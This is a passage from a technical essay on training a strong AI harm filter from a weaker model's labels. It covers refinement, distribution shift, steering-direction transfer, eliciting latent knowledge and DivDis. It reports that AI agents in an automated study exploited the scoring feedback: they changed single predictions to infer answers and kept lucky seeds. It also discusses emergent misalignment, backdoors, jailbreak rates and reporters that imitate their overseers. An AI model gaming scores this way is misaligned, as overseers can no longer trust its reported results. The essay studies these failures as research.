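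Somerstep and colleagues recommend *refinement* instead. The developer puts several weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt and asks it to write new answers to the other questions, then trains it on those answers. When the examples in its prompt were in pirate dialect, GPT-3.5 used the dialect in an answer naming Paul Newman. The method also helped teach mathematical reasoning and a style of explanation.

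Harm is a harder case. The proofs assume that the weak model, however inaccurate, doesn't lean towards any of the strong model's other concepts. This is reasonable for pirates, because a wrong actor's name is no evidence for a different style of speech. But the weak model's mistakes about harm lean heavily towards "sounds dangerous", which matches 97% of its labels, while the intended concept matches 86%. If the strong model knew those two rates and treated the mismatches as random, twenty examples in its prompt would typically shift the odds towards "sounds dangerous" by a factor of more than 200. It would then relabel the requests by whether they sound dangerous, and group C would still be labelled harmless.

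Refinement has limits even when the assumption holds. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, ask which methods are *consistent*, meaning that they converge on the right answer as the amount of data grows. In a broader version of the framework, neither training on weak labels nor refinement is. Training combines two biased sources, as before. Refinement fails because the strong model sometimes infers the wrong concept from its examples. If *q(k′)* is how often concept *k′* is the right one for a question, then the strong model uses concept *k* with probability

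*Σₖ′ q(k′) · P(model infers k when k′ is right)*

Unless the model's inferences are perfect, this generally differs from *q(k)*, and the refined answers blend the concepts the model infers. If it inferred the intended concept of harm 60% of the time and "sounds dangerous" 40% of the time, it would label a request in group C harmful only 60% of the time. Asking about more requests wouldn't change that proportion.

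The same paper describes a consistent procedure that separates the blend into its parts. It uses both the strong model's original behaviour and the weak labels, since neither is enough alone. The paper describes the procedure as idealised and probably impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The procedure mainly shows that better methods could exist.

### When the requests change

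In the basic experiment, the teacher labels examples like those it was trained on. A deployed guard model will receive new kinds of requests, and its mistakes on them may follow different patterns.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained teachers on ordinary photographs and had them label images affected by 19 kinds of corruption. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19. A student recovered about 61% of the gap on ordinary photographs, but an average of under 2% on three sets of images from unfamiliar cameras, hospitals and periods.

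One of their tests is close to our subject. The teacher learned which of two chatbot replies was more helpful, then labelled which of two replies was more harmless. The student recovered 22% of the gap, measured by how often GPT-4o preferred its replies. A student whose teacher had learned about harmlessness directly recovered 23%. The small difference may understate what was lost by using the helpfulness teacher, because its student had three times as many examples.

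The paper's remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models and learns how much weight to give each one as it trains the student. Training starts with the examples they all agree on. In the helpfulness test, RAVEN raised the share of the gap recovered to 59%. In most of the experiments, the weak models differed only in their random starting points, and the authors doubt that this captures the variety of human judges. Guard models that all react to the same alarming words would agree about most of group B, so their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

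A different problem arises when the proportions of familiar cases change. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied tasks in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In one set of pictures, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land, so a model can label most of them correctly from the background alone. The minority group is the birds shown against the opposite background. In a harm filter, alarming language corresponds to the background, and the minority is groups B and C, which make up 130 of the 1,000 requests in the constructed example.

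Liu and colleagues proved, for a simplified form of training, that the student always outperforms its teacher if it has enough labels and minority cases are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the examples the teacher labels. The student's advantage tends to shrink as the difference between the two proportions grows, and it can disappear however many labels there are. Experiments on four sets of images showed the same pattern. When the teacher had learned from data with few or no minority cases, adding more of them to the examples it labelled reduced the student's advantage.

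A developer who worries about groups B and C might collect more requests from them, but if the weak model labels those requests, they may do more harm than good. The theory may understate this risk, because it assumes that the teacher would label the minority correctly if it had enough data, which isn't true of the weak model and group C.

The proposed remedy is to retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, with a softer penalty for strongly disagreeing with a label. This improved accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models and settings, and raised accuracy on the group of birds with the lowest accuracy by a relative 21% on average. With teachers trained on unbalanced data, it worked partly by removing minority cases from the training set. For a harm filter, that could mean dropping much of B and C. Training on the remaining examples, mostly A and D, would remove the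 distortion but leave the match underdetermined.

### Anthropic's automated study

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways to train a model with 4 billion parameters on the labels of one with 0.5 billion. Both models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results.

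Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000.

Several of the agents' methods decide which weak labels to trust, an approach that *Trust Functions* (2026) also recommends. One of them recovered 75% of the gap by keeping the half of the examples whose labels best fitted how the strong model groups texts. A label scored well if a simple classifier could predict it from the strong model's internal state and similar texts had the same label. This should work well against scattered mistakes. But the weak model flags 89% of group B and none of group C, so its labels there are predictable and consistent, and the method would probably keep most of the wrong ones.

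Another method recovered 78% and seems more promising for harm. It prompts the untrained strong model for its own label in several ways, then uses each model's confidence and whether they agree to estimate how likely the weak label is to be wrong. If the strong model confidently labels killing a Python process as harmless, its label can outweigh the weak one.

The agents had feedback based on the true answers, so their success doesn't mean that weak labels alone are nearly enough. They trained the models on the weak labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and use the resulting scores to guide their search. Some changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct answer from the change in score. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. On the coding task, some ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they needed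 neither the weak labels nor the strong model.

A developer without clean labels for harm would have to find a method on another task and hope it carried over. Wen and colleagues tested this by applying two of the methods to mathematics and coding, changing only the methods' settings. The best method worked on both tasks. The other failed only on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much weaker there.

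They also tested the method based on the strong model's own opinion with Claude Sonnet 4 as the strong model, using Anthropic's production training system and helpfulness data. It improved the result by half a point, which could be due to chance. The model's untrained preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they asked for those preferences badly, since they let the model give only a one-word choice between two replies, without reasoning first.

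For group C, the result would depend entirely on the strong model's judgement before training, because the weak model labels all 40 requests harmless. The strong model could correct those labels only if it already classified the requests as harmful when asked. Its answer would depend on how the developer worded the question, and the developer couldn't use the weak labels to check whether the wording was right.

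## Transferring the concept by mapping internal representations

Training on weak labels gives the strong model only the weak model's judgments about harm. A developer who can read both models' activations can instead find the direction for harm in the weak model, learn a mapping between the two models' activations, and use it to transfer that direction to the strong model. This method needs no harm labels for the strong model.

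### Translating between two sets of coordinates

The developer can compute the direction as a difference between average activations, as Tsatsos did, but the result is a list of numbers in the weak model's coordinates. The strong model's list usually has a different length, and even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect the fiftieth number to mean the same thing in both models.

To translate, the developer runs both models on the same ordinary text and records both sets of activations. If *x* is the weak model's list for some piece of text and *y* is the strong model's, the developer looks for a matrix *M* and an offset *b* that make the average squared error in

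*y ≈ Mx + b*

as small as possible. Mathematicians call this an affine map. A direction is a difference between two points, so the offset cancels, and a direction *v* in the weak model becomes *Mv* in the strong one.

Researchers usually test the result by *steering*. They add a multiple of *Mv* to the strong model's activations while it generates text and check whether its answers change in the expected way.

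### The linear transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that such a map exists between any two models that learned from the same data and share a tokenizer (the rules for splitting text into tokens). Specifically, they propose that for some pair of layers, one from each model, the equation above holds approximately for all inputs of the kind the models learned from.

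Their argument starts from a universal set of features that all such models draw on. Let *u* be the sum of the features active on some input, in a space with more dimensions than either model has. Each model represents *u* in compressed form, as *x = Pu* in one and *y = Qu* in the other, leaving out the offsets. To get from *x* to *y*, we estimate *u* by applying *P⁺*, the matrix that comes closest to undoing *P*, and then apply *Q*, so *M = QP⁺*.

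According to the paper, this works only if both models activate the same features to the same degree. The weak model's compression must also preserve everything that the strong model's preserves, because *P⁺* can't restore what *P* has discarded. A weak model that represents group C exactly as it represents harmless requests violates at least one of these conditions.

The paper offers two kinds of evidence, both from Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, open models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. One compares sparse-autoencoder dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, and the match it found is probably no better than chance. The best linear map from the 9B dictionary to the 2B one left an error of about 114. If each feature's direction has length 1, as is usual, the 2B dictionary has a total length of √16,384, or 128. A feature in the 9B dictionary has 3,584 coordinates, so even between unrelated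 dictionaries, the best map would leave an error of about √(16,384 − 3,584), or 113. The same procedure left a far larger error for random matrices, presumably because their entries were larger. A match would have been surprising anyway, since the features in separately trained dictionaries come in no particular order.

The steering tests are better evidence. The researchers fitted a map on ten million tokens of general text and used it to transfer directions for writing in capital letters, mentioning dogs and writing in French to the 9B model, where they had the intended effects. In one example, a passage about religion and confusion turned into one about a dog-catcher and fleas. Mapping from the 2B dictionary's features worked better than mapping from its raw activations, which fits the theory, because recovering features from activations loses some information.

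Bello and colleagues also transferred a direction that affects whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. The transferred direction had much the same effect as one computed in the receiving model, whether the transfer was from a small model to a large one or the reverse, but they averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength.

Their largest test used 13 sets of two-choice questions on subjects such as narcissism, openness and ethics. They measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer under its own steering direction and under the carried one, then correlated the two sets of preferences. The average correlation for each set ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same 9B model answered the same questions both times, and the correlation would have been 1 if neither direction had done anything.

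The authors point out that the map may not be unique, particularly when the larger model has more dimensions. Their hypothesis requires only an approximate fit, and several maps might fit ordinary text about equally well but map the same direction to different directions. The choice of map probably matters most for directions along which representations of ordinary text hardly vary. A direction for harm could easily be one of these, since few web pages resemble a request for dangerous help. The authors also leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion, and whether the method works between models with different tokenizers.

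### Joining two models together

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, test affine maps more directly. They run the first part of a small model, use a map to translate its activations, and run the rest of a larger model on the result. They train a map in each direction, with a penalty when translating activations to the other model and back doesn't recover the originals.

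With two sizes of GPT-2, the joined model had an average prediction error of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the larger one alone. The larger model's later layers therefore could not make up for what the small model had left out. With Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the joined model did worse than either model alone.

Chen and colleagues also studied which features transfer well between models. They had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the structure but change the subject, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version and semantic otherwise. Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The researchers suggest that larger models use many of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. A feature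 for innocent-looking questions that would help a poisoner would have a very specific meaning.

Their experiments with languages show how uneven the results can be. They computed a direction for each of 20 European languages in Gemma 2 2B and used it to steer the 9B model:

| Language | Answers in that language, using the 9B model's own direction | Using the direction carried from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
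| German | 85% | 83% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

The Greek result is worrying because the map failed to transfer the concept even though both models had it. The 2B model's own direction for Greek made that model answer in Greek 85% of the time. Languages that were more common in the web text used to fit the map transferred better. Unusual kinds of harmful requests could also fail to transfer if they are rare in that text. The French result shows that a model's own direction isn't always the best one available.

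Joining two models successfully doesn't prove that they share concepts either. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes maps that used clues neither model had used before. Those maps were trained on a task that the clues helped with. A map trained only to match activations on ordinary text has less opportunity to use such clues.

### Safety directions that work in several models

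Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* that developers can sometimes avoid collecting dangerous material for a new model, even when it does a different job from the old one. They computed a safety direction in a language model from 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair described a safe and an unsafe version of nearly the same scene, such as a man lying still on a pavement and a bloodied corpse in the same place. They then transferred the direction to image generators, using maps fitted only on 27,000 harmless captions and other texts.

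The table gives the share of images that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe, across 4,703 prompts chosen to elicit unsafe images. The transferred directions come from Llama-3.1-8B. The regression map is the kind described above, with a penalty on large weights. The rotation map can rotate the activations but not stretch them.

| Image generator | No steering | Generator's own direction | Carried by regression | Carried by rotation | Random direction |
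|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 9.6% | 12.4% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 16.3% | 17.1% | 8.7% | 22.2% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 9.1% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 17.1% |

The regression maps did nearly as well as directions computed from unsafe prompts in the generator itself. The rotation maps appeared to do even better, but partly because they degraded the images. On Z-Image-Turbo, a standard measure of how far the images are from real ones rose from 31.7 to 73.5. A random direction also removed over 40% of the unsafe images from the last two generators, but it considerably reduced image quality.

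Poppi and colleagues also tried separate directions for different categories of unsafe content. When they chose the directions using each prompt's known category, they got fewer unsafe images than with one overall direction, for a similar loss of accuracy. A deployed filter would have to infer the category. The harm is usually visible in a prompt for an unsafe image, unlike in most harmful requests, so these tests contain little that resembles group C.

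Safety directions also transfer between language models of different sizes. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied models that can call software tools, for example to process job applications, and again fitted their maps on harmless inputs only. The transferred direction reduced unsafe tool calls by about 8 percentage points in a model with 14 billion parameters and by 35 points in one with 70 billion. The larger figure is uncertain because it ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which AI model judged the calls. The researchers didn't try to reduce unsafe calls in a third model, which had made none in the tests used to set the strength. Transferred directions had no consistent advantage over the larger models' own directions.

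A direction can sometimes be transferred without a map. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have activation vectors of the same length, so Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, copied a safety direction from each into the other. They built the direction into the model's weights to strengthen its refusals and measured how often jailbreaks succeeded. On the hardest set of jailbreaks, the success rate against the smaller model fell from 81% to 44% with its own direction and to 35% with the larger model's. The success rate against the larger model fell from 83% to 73% with its own direction, but only to 77% with the smaller model's.

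The authors suggest that the larger model had learned a clearer representation of safety. If so, this is discouraging for our developer, who needs to transfer a concept from a small model to a large one. But the result comes from a single pair of models, and it's surprising that copying worked at all between networks with no obvious reason to share coordinates. A random direction of the same length would have been a useful comparison. All these directions may also have more to do with refusing than with recognising harm, and chat models represent the two separately.

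### What can't come through the map

A small example shows what a map can and can't transfer. Suppose the weak model has only two activations, *s* and *t*. *s* is 1 if a request sounds dangerous (groups A and B) and 0 if it doesn't (C and D), while *t* measures how technical the request is, which is unrelated to harm. The strong model has both of these and a third, *r*, which is 1 if an answer would really help someone do harm (A and C) and 0 otherwise.

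The developer fits a map on the two models' activations for the 1,000 requests. It can reproduce *s* and *t* exactly, but it has to estimate *r* from *s*. The best estimate is 0.57 for requests that sound dangerous, since 120 of those 210 would really help, and 0.05 for the rest. The map is therefore

*(s, t) → (s, t, 0.05 + 0.52s)*

The map sends equally technical requests from A and B to the same point, and it does the same with requests from C and D. Its outputs form a plane in the strong model's three-dimensional space, because two inputs can't produce more than two independent directions. The direction for real help, (0, 0, 1), isn't one of the directions in that plane, so no direction in the weak model maps to it.

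The same limit applies to real models. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 activations per layer and the 9B model has 3,584, so a map from the smaller model misses at least 1,280 dimensions of the larger one. Chen and colleagues note that a dictionary transferred from the small model can only read and write features within a space that has as many dimensions as the small model. Bonás and colleagues used even narrower maps, which pass through 256 components regardless of the receiving model's size.

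Counting dimensions isn't enough to tell whether the concept can transfer, though. A weak model can represent distinctions that don't affect its verdicts, and the concept we want may be among them. If so, clean labels could identify the right direction in the weak model, and the map might transfer it to the stronger one. But two models of equal width can still differ in what they represent. If the weak model has identical activations for two requests, any map, linear or nonlinear, gives them identical translations.

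However, the map turns the weak model's direction for "sounds dangerous", (1, 0), into (1, 0, 0.52). This carried direction points partly towards real help, which the weak model has no information about. The 0.52 comes from the strong model's own activations, in which *r* tends to be higher when *s* is. If the developer scores requests by their position along this direction, group A gets 1.52, B 1, C 0.52 and D 0. A cut-off of 1.2 would flag only group A, so the carried direction can distinguish A from B, which the weak model couldn't do.

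This doesn't fix the method. No cut-off flags A and C without also flagging B, because the map adds real help only in a fixed proportion to alarming language. A developer who sets the cut-off to match the weak model's flags will put it below 1, since flagging B as well as A raises the overlap score, and the method will again pick out "sounds dangerous".

The standard way to transfer a probe loses even this accidental benefit. The developer fits a second map from the strong model to the weak one, uses it to translate the strong model's activations into the weak model's representation space, and applies the weak model's probe there. In the example, this procedure ignores *r* completely.

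### What a steering test shows

A successful steering test shows that the transferred direction had the expected effect on the test prompts. The developer of a filter needs to know whether the direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a direction can be good at steering but bad at separating, or the reverse.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured this in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and sentiment, it compared directions ranging from one designed to detect the concept to the plain difference between averages, while keeping the disturbance to unrelated text constant. The best detectors ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference between averages. But the best detector of truthfulness changed the models'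 answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between averages did.

The same gap appeared when Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions between models. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance performance, while transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect. The maps used for the transfer accounted for 48% to 70% of the variation in the receiving model's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. They conclude that these tests show what a direction does in the receiving model, but that the two models' representations may still differ.

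Steering a larger model can work even where reading its activations mostly fails. *VERS* (2026) transferred a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to related models with up to 235 billion, where it shortened the models' reasoning and reduced the doubts they expressed. The same project also used a tool that describes the small model's activations in words and rebuilds them from the description. The rebuilt activations recovered 63% of the variation on the small model, but only 33% to 39% on two larger models connected to the tool by maps. The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger model.

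A direction can also pass a steering test without representing the concept. As a control, Bonás and colleagues computed a direction from shuffled labels, which contain no information about which inputs led to unsafe calls. In one test on the 70-billion-parameter model, this control direction shifted the rate of unsafe calls by 46.5 points, while the carried direction shifted it by 27.5.

For groups B and C, the more basic problem is that steering adds the same vector for every request. In the example, it raises *s* and *r* by the same amounts for all four groups, so the distance between A and B doesn't change. Suppose the strong model refuses whenever *s + r* exceeds 1.5, so that at first it refuses only group A. Adding 1 to either *s* or *r* makes it refuse B and C as well, so a developer who saw only the refusals couldn't tell which direction had caused them.

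The usual test prompts don't help either. Bello and colleagues computed their refusal direction from plainly harmful requests and everyday instructions, then tested it on more plainly harmful requests, so nothing in the test resembled group B or C. To learn whether a transferred direction places those two groups correctly, the developer has to measure where their requests fall along it and compare the results with clean labels.

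## Choosing between candidates that fit the labels equally well

In the constructed example, even perfect labels on the obvious requests in groups A and D can't separate "sounds dangerous" from the intended concept. Researchers have studied this kind of tie mainly as the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to report the information it has about things its trainers can't check.

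### Two reporters

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It can predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. After some sequences, the diamond would be gone but the camera would still show it in place, for instance if a robber put a fake screen in front of the camera. The predictor must represent the screen somewhere, or it couldn't predict the picture. So the owners train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the training answers, but only for scenes simple enough for them to judge with confidence.

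Two different reporters would get a perfect score on those scenes. The *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's model of the world and reports its location. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only where a person would be fooled, and the training data contain no such scenes. If people do make mistakes in the training answers, the simulator fits better, because it copies the mistakes.

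In the constructed example, the intended concept corresponds to the translator. "Sounds dangerous" is close to a simulator of the weak model, since it predicts 97% of that model's verdicts.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves both observations as theorems. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator, which we have been calling distortion. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor one agent with a perfect score over another *may* produce one that simulates the evaluator, which is underdetermination. The proofs assume that the people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so the problem arises even when their ontologies match.

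Methods that aren't indifferent could still succeed under the second theorem. Christiano and colleagues look for some property other than accuracy that would favour the translator. Simplicity is one candidate, but it may stop favouring the translator as the predictor becomes more detailed. A translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, while a simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, but the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gains detail and the simulator doesn't. The same problem arises with harm. A rule for spotting alarming language stays short however capable the strong model is, while a rule for spotting real help may draw on much of what the model knows about chemistry and computers, so a preference for simple rules could easily select "sounds dangerous".

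Christiano and colleagues also consider comparing a reporter's answers across similar inputs. If two scenes are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, the reporter is probably a simulator. A developer could test a harm filter in the same way by writing the same dangerous question in alarming and in innocent language. A filter that blocks only the alarming version is responding to the wording. Christiano and colleagues object that a bad reporter could also learn to keep its answers consistent.

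The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A simulator can also get this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video. These are worst-case arguments, though. Christiano and colleagues drop a proposal as soon as they can construct one plausible case where it fails, so a rejected proposal may still work on most real models.

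### Extrapolating from easy cases

A forum reply to Christiano and colleagues discusses whether any automatic method could solve the problem in general, subject to two requirements. The method must be *safe*, meaning its reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, though it may answer no when the truth is yes. The method must also *generalise*, meaning the reporter answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set that people labelled. For a harm filter, "yes" would mean that a request is harmless.

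If a method meets these requirements for every easy set short of the full one, a developer could use it to train a reporter that answers every case correctly, starting from labels on easy cases alone. After each round, the developer would add the newly answered cases to the easy set and train again, getting at least one more case. Mistakes never build up because no yes is ever wrong, and the process can stop only when no cases are left.

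The reply expresses doubt that this is possible, because extending a concept to an unfamiliar case often depends on what people want the concept for. In its example, a surgical plan turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem healthy and then starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would make no difference to its owner. Examples of ordinary healthy dogs don't contain information about what people want the concept for, and a method needs that information even to determine that it should stop extrapolating. Its authors hoped to prove that no method can meet both requirements, but they didn't find a proof.

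Some other participants objected that the labels contain a fixed amount of information and that training a model on its own predictions adds none. The authors agreed, but replied that we don't know how much information the labels contain, so each round might only work out something they already imply. Participants also objected that absolute safety is unrealistic and small risks accumulate. If each round had a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding a wrong yes, a thousand rounds would have a 63% chance of adding at least one.

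The most convincing objection is to the assumption that the process can always continue. It may instead stop at a set of cases that is larger than the easy set but far from complete. That could be enough, because a reporter that labels the mirror-image dog ambiguous still lets a planner choose plans whose results aren't ambiguous.

Another participant suggested a shorter argument. If one can construct two situations in which all the easy labels are the same but the right answer to some new case differs, a safe method can't answer yes in that case. The authors replied that the same reasoning would seem to rule out learning to tell cats from dogs, which classifiers do all the time. But those classifiers come with no guarantee, and they work because the concept people had in mind is usually easy for the classifier to learn.

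This shorter argument fits the constructed example well. With labels only for groups A and D, a safe method can't declare any of the 130 requests in B and C harmless. A developer can build a safe filter without choosing between the candidates by blocking everything that either one flags. The filter would stop all 160 harmful requests but also block all 90 harmless ones in group B, so it would be right about 910 of the 1,000. It is safe only if the intended concept is one of the candidates.

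### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Li and Cai prove that unlabelled requests, though easy to collect, can't in general determine which candidate is right, however many a developer has. In their example, a developer has two weak models and must decide how much weight to give each one's scores when training a student.

Let *u*, *z* and *v* be independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The first weak model scores an input as 2*u* + *z* + *v*, and the second scores it as −2*u* + *z* − *v*. The true score is *u*/2 + *v* in one world and −*u*/2 − *v* in the other. Without true scores, the developer can't tell the two worlds apart.

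The student can represent *u* and *z* but not *v*. If the first weak model gets weight *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*, the student learns the score (4*w* − 2)*u* + *z*. The part of the truth it can represent is *u*/2 in the first world and −*u*/2 in the second. The best weight in the first world therefore makes 4*w* − 2 equal to 1/2, and the best weight in the second makes it equal to −1/2.

| | True score is *u*/2 + *v* | True score is −(*u*/2 + *v*) |
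|---|---|---|
| Best weights for the two weak models | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
| Student's squared error, compared with its teacher's, after training on the first weak model alone | 1 higher | 3 lower |

Equal weights add 1/4 to the student's squared error in both worlds, and no method without clean labels can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

The developer lacks just one fact, which is whether the true score tends to rise or fall with *u*. If these were the only two possible worlds, a single accurate clean label would identify the right one, because the two true scores have opposite signs for every input. More generally, Li and Cai show that with *n* random clean labels, the extra error from choosing imperfect weights is roughly

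*σ²d / n*

where *σ²* is the variance of the noise in the labels and *d* measures how many independent comparisons between the possible students remain open. With *m* weak models, *d* is at most *m* − 1, even if the student has thousands of features. In simulations with *d* equal to 2, 4 and 8, the extra error was 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65 times *σ²/n*.

These results cover squared error and students whose scores depend linearly on the labels, such as a probe trained with fixed settings on a frozen model. They don't cover training a whole network, and all the experiments use artificial data. The formula also assumes that errors in the clean labels average to zero for every kind of input.

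Random labeling can also easily miss a rare group. If a group makes up a share *p* of the inputs, the probability that *n* randomly chosen inputs include none from that group is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Group C makes up 4% of the requests, so a developer who labels 25 random requests has a 36% chance of seeing none from group C, and would need to label 74 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Which candidate a model learns

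Training produces a single model even when the labels fit several candidates, so something other than the labels must decide between them. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which narrow training had unexpectedly broad effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) describes the original discovery, in which GPT-4o gave stereotypically malicious answers to unrelated questions after researchers fine-tuned it on code with deliberate security flaws. "Write insecure code" and "behave badly" both fit the training examples, and the model moved towards the broader one. Wang and colleagues found the same effect, known as emergent misalignment, under other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning.

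According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, models can learn just the narrow task, but the general solution is more stable and more efficient. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the broad effect. An earlier update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how the researchers produced models that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other domains. This penalty provides information about exactly the cases where the narrow and broad candidates differ, much as clean labels on groups B and C would.

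The broader candidate isn't always obvious. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The researchers offer an explanation, but they distinguish explaining such a result afterwards from predicting the effect of training on a new dataset.

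Other researchers doubt how robust these effects are. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples had responses of different lengths. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested, and notes that measured misalignment changes substantially with the choice of judge or threshold. Response length might also fit the labels used to train a harm filter, in which case the filter could learn length instead of harm.

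A model's state before training gives some indication of what it will learn. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that models' activations on test questions before the narrow training predicted how well aligned their answers would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a better-behaved model that fitted the training data equally well, but found no strong example.

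Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied this dependence under much tighter control. They trained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random starting points and the order of their data. They then taught each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test examples mixed cities from both groups.

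The models had been almost equally good at their original task, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Models that failed the mixed test did as well on new examples of the familiar kind as models that passed it. The difference came from each model's internal map of the cities. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy a good model's internal representation, the two models' accuracy on mixed examples rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to copy the good model's outputs instead left it at about 7%.

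Two versions of a strong model could therefore do equally well on groups A and D but differ from each other on B and C. These experiments don't show which concept of harm a model would use. A preference for broad solutions doesn't settle it, because "A or B" and "A or C" are both broader than A alone.

### Training candidates to disagree

A developer can train several candidates and choose between them, rather than accept whichever one training happens to produce. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train the candidates together and then collect labels only for examples on which they differ. In their example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could go by the animal and another by the background, and both would label every photograph correctly. A single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which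 classifier is right.

The method, DivDis, has three steps:

1. Give one network several output layers, called heads, and train every head to fit the labels.
2. At the same time, penalise any pair of heads whose predictions on a separate, unlabelled collection are statistically dependent.
3. Ask for correct labels on the cases where the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most right.

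The penalty is designed to make the heads' predictions independent because two heads can disagree and still rely on the same feature. For example, a head that reversed all of another head's predictions on the unlabelled cases would disagree with it completely.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the bird pictures described earlier, changed so that the background perfectly predicted the training labels. On the worst-performing group of birds, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy. Two separately trained models reached 34.8% together, and using extra labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%. Training the same model twice tends to produce the same shortcut, so there is no good candidate to choose. With 4 extra labels, DivDis beat two other methods that used 128.

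In the constructed example, suppose that each DivDis head must block group A and pass group D, as the labels require, but can either block or pass each of groups B and C. The possible heads are then "A", "A or B", "A or C" and "A, B or C". DivDis penalizes the mutual information between two heads, which measures how much information one head's verdicts give about the other's. Over the 1,000 requests, this is lowest for "A or B" with "A or C", at 0.20 bits. The next lowest pair, "A" with "A, B or C", has 0.28 bits. So the method would ideally find the two candidates that we want to compare, which disagree only on requests from B or C.

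This depends on the mix of requests. If the unlabelled requests were almost all B and C, the same two candidates would nearly always contradict each other, so the penalty would steer the heads away from that pair.

The developer also has to leave the weak model's labels for B and C out of the first step. Otherwise those labels would push every head towards learning "sounds dangerous". Lee and colleagues designed the method for data that fit several explanations equally well, so it makes distortion solvable only if the developer can recognise the doubtful requests and set their labels aside.

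Two heads may also be too few. A correct "harmless" label on a request from B rules out "A or B" and "A, B or C", but leaves "A" and "A or C". A correct "harmful" label on a request from C then rules out "A", leaving "A or C". To choose among all four candidates, the developer needs at least one correct label from B and one from C.

### How many reviews a choice takes

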